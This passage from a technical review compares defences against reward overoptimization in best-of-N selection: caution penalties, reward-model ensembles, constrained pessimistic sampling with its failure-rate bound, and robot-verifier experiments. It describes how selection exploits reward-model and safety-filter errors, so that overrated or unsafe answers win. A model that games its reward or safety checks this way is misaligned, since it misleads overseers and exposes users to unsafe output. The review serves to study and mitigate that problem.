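| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

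Ignoring the reward score and returning the most familiar answer worked best on the two harder sets, so the reward model was evidently doing more harm than good there. Some of the penalty's success may come from formatting, since it moved the long wrong answer without the required final line from first place among 1,000 to 996th.

When the predictor had to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9% at N = 512. Larger predictors also lowered accuracy, because they reproduced the features of unusual answers too well to flag them.

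The paper predicts that caution will also work for safety, but its experiments cover only reasoning tasks. Penalizing unfamiliar answers might remove dangerous instructions written as a verse play, but it would not remove a familiar kind of unsafe answer that the filter regularly misses. It would also count against good answers written in an unusual style.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

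Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and another 2.4, 2.5, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.4. Selecting by the mean picks the first answer, 2.6 to 2.4, because of one outlier. Selecting by the minimum picks the second, 2.3 to 1.9, as does selecting by the mean minus half the variance, 2.40 to 1.88.

The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Results from the two cautious rules did not decline as N grew, but results from the mean did when some labels were wrong.

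Later researchers reduced the resources needed to run several models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with several small output layers and takes the minimum of their outputs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other variants, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model, but notes that ensembles often still take more resources to train or run.

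Errors that all the members share are harder to deal with. Combining the scores did not prevent the surge in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* puts a number on the loss. If J models have equally noisy errors with an average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number is worth more than two. The standard deviation of the error falls by only 23% with five models and at most 29%.

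Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the errors they share. If all of them overrate confident answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were better. The paper proves that the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so subtracting the variance doesn't protect against shared errors.

With several cost models, the cautious choice is to use the highest score. If the models are five independent and equally noisy ones, that score averages 1.16 standard deviations above the true cost. Taking the maximum therefore works partly as a safety margin and rejects more safe answers.

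### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues apply the χ² penalty after the safety filter. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, has four steps:

1. Draw N answers and discard those the filter rejects. If none of the m remaining answers is left, abstain.
2. Clip the reward scores to a fixed range, so that anything above the top counts as the top and anything below the bottom as the bottom.
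3. Find the ℓ at which the weights w_i = max(0, (r̃_i − ℓ)/β) average one, where r̃_i is the clipped score.
4. Return answer i with probability w_i/m.

Clipping stops an enormous score from earning an enormous weight. If the range has width R, no weight can exceed 1 + R/β.

For the same candidates C, D and E, with β = 1 and a range from 0 to 4, the weights average one at ℓ = 0.33, and the chances of being selected are 56%, 39% and 6%. With β = 0.2, C's chance rises to 92% and E's falls to zero. With β = 10, all three chances are between 31% and 36%. In the hard case, the candidates' probabilities of being unsafe were 95%, 17% and 1%. Plain selection returns C, so its risk is 95%. The method lowers this to about 59% at β = 1, while choosing at random gives 38%.

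### How far the failure rate can rise

Let κ be the contamination, the unsafe share of accepted answers. For constrained pessimistic sampling, the failure rate when at least one answer passes is at most

κ + √((R/β) · κ(1 − κ)).

The excess over κ equals the covariance between an answer's weight and an indicator that is 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The indicator's standard deviation is √(κ(1 − κ)). The weights average 1 and never exceed 1 + R/β, so their mean square is at most 1 + R/β, their variance is at most R/β, and their standard deviation is at most √(R/β).

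In the toy problem, κ is 0.025 and R is 4. With β = 1, the excess is at most √(4 × 0.025 × 0.975) = 0.31, so the failure rate cannot exceed 34%. In the simulation, the failure rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, while under plain selection it reached 99.96%.

The general theorem's bound is loose for this method because it covers any rule with the same limit on concentration. Since no weight exceeds 1 + R/β, the unsafe share can grow by at most that factor. This gives a tighter limit of 5 × 2.5% = 12.5%.

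N doesn't appear in the bound because a larger batch doesn't raise the maximum weight. In plain selection the maximum weight does grow with the batch, since the winner among m accepted answers has a weight of m and the others have zero. In a finite batch, the bound applies with that batch's own unsafe share, which averages κ across batches. Averaging over batches cannot make the bound worse, because √(κ(1 − κ)) is concave in κ.

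The guarantee cannot be better than κ, because the method has no information about which accepted answers are unsafe. Even with an infinite β, it chooses among the accepted answers at random, which fails at rate κ. The actual failure rate can be lower if the reward model tends to score safe answers higher, as in the toy problem at β = 1.

A developer needs an estimate of κ to use the bound. Wachi and colleagues show that κ is at most the safety model's mean squared error divided by b²q, where b is the minimum passing score and q is the share of answers that pass. In the toy problem this gives 4.1%, compared with the true value of 2.5%. Measuring the mean squared error still requires trusted safety labels.

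A smaller β makes selection follow the reward score more closely, and the failure becomes more frequent again. With 8,192 draws, the toy problem's failure rate was 1.5% at β = 1, 4.2% at β = 0.1 and 15.2% at β = 0.02. True reward was highest with β between about 0.5 and 1, so selecting less aggressively did not reduce true reward in this problem.

### Results with language models and robots

In the language-model experiment with the Beaver reward model, constrained pessimistic sampling kept the failure rate closer than plain selection did to the rate for a random accepted answer. The selected answers' reward scores also rose less. With the Skywork reward model, plain selection failed less often than the pessimistic method, at 6.8% versus 8.7% for N = 256. Skywork gave its highest scores mostly to safe answers, so weakening the ranking discarded useful information.

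Khattar and colleagues tested softened selection among 75 candidate actions on simulated robots. They divided the scores by their typical spread and tried four values of η. The table compares ordinary selection with the settings they highlight.

| Fault in the verifier | η | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
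| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The improvement with position errors is small enough to be due to chance. Even the rise from 48.7% to 53.0% is only about 1.5 standard errors if the 600 attempts per setting were independent. Reporting the best of several settings also tends to overstate the improvement, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

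With a perfect verifier, ordinary selection completed 49.8% of attempts safely, fewer than softened selection did with either arm fault. Softening may therefore be compensating for something other than the faults. The verifier's scores cover only the next five control steps, so the action with the highest score may not be the best for the whole task. Testing softened selection with the perfect verifier would help show whether softening compensates for the faults or for this short horizon.

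Refitting the safety and task weights with the method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* had mixed results across the benchmark, but it helped on the hardest human-safety tasks with an arm that responded too strongly. In that setting, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50, and attempts with violations fell from 6 to 2. The refit also changed how strongly the selection rule depended on the scores, so these results don't isolate the effect of rebalancing safety and task progress.

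### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What the developer must supply | What it gives up when the scores are good |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller N | An N that suits the prompts | Good answers that only a larger batch would contain |
| Softened best-of-N | A sharpness η | The best answer in the batch, whenever chance picks another |
| HedgeTune | Trusted scores for a sample of answers | Little beyond the cost of labelling |
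| χ² pessimism | β, ideally from the reward error and the rarity of good answers | The best answer, as with softening |
| Caution | Access to the reward model's internals, typical prompts and a penalty weight | Good answers in an unusual style |
| Ensemble | Several models with different errors | Computing time, and answers that one member underrates |
| Constrained pessimistic sampling | β and a clipping range, plus κ for a numerical guarantee | The best accepted answer, and any ranking above the clipping limit |

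Limiting how much the unsafe share can grow can mean giving up much of the gain in reward. Suppose the reward model is perfect, true rewards among accepted answers are normal, and the developer clips scores at two standard deviations either side of the mean. The best of 100 accepted answers is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than a random one. With a large batch, constrained pessimistic sampling at β = 1 gains 0.80 standard deviations, about a third as much, and the unsafe share can grow at most fivefold. At β = 0.1, it gains 1.73, about two thirds as much, but the limit rises to 41-fold, which guarantees nothing if 2.5% of accepted answers are unsafe.
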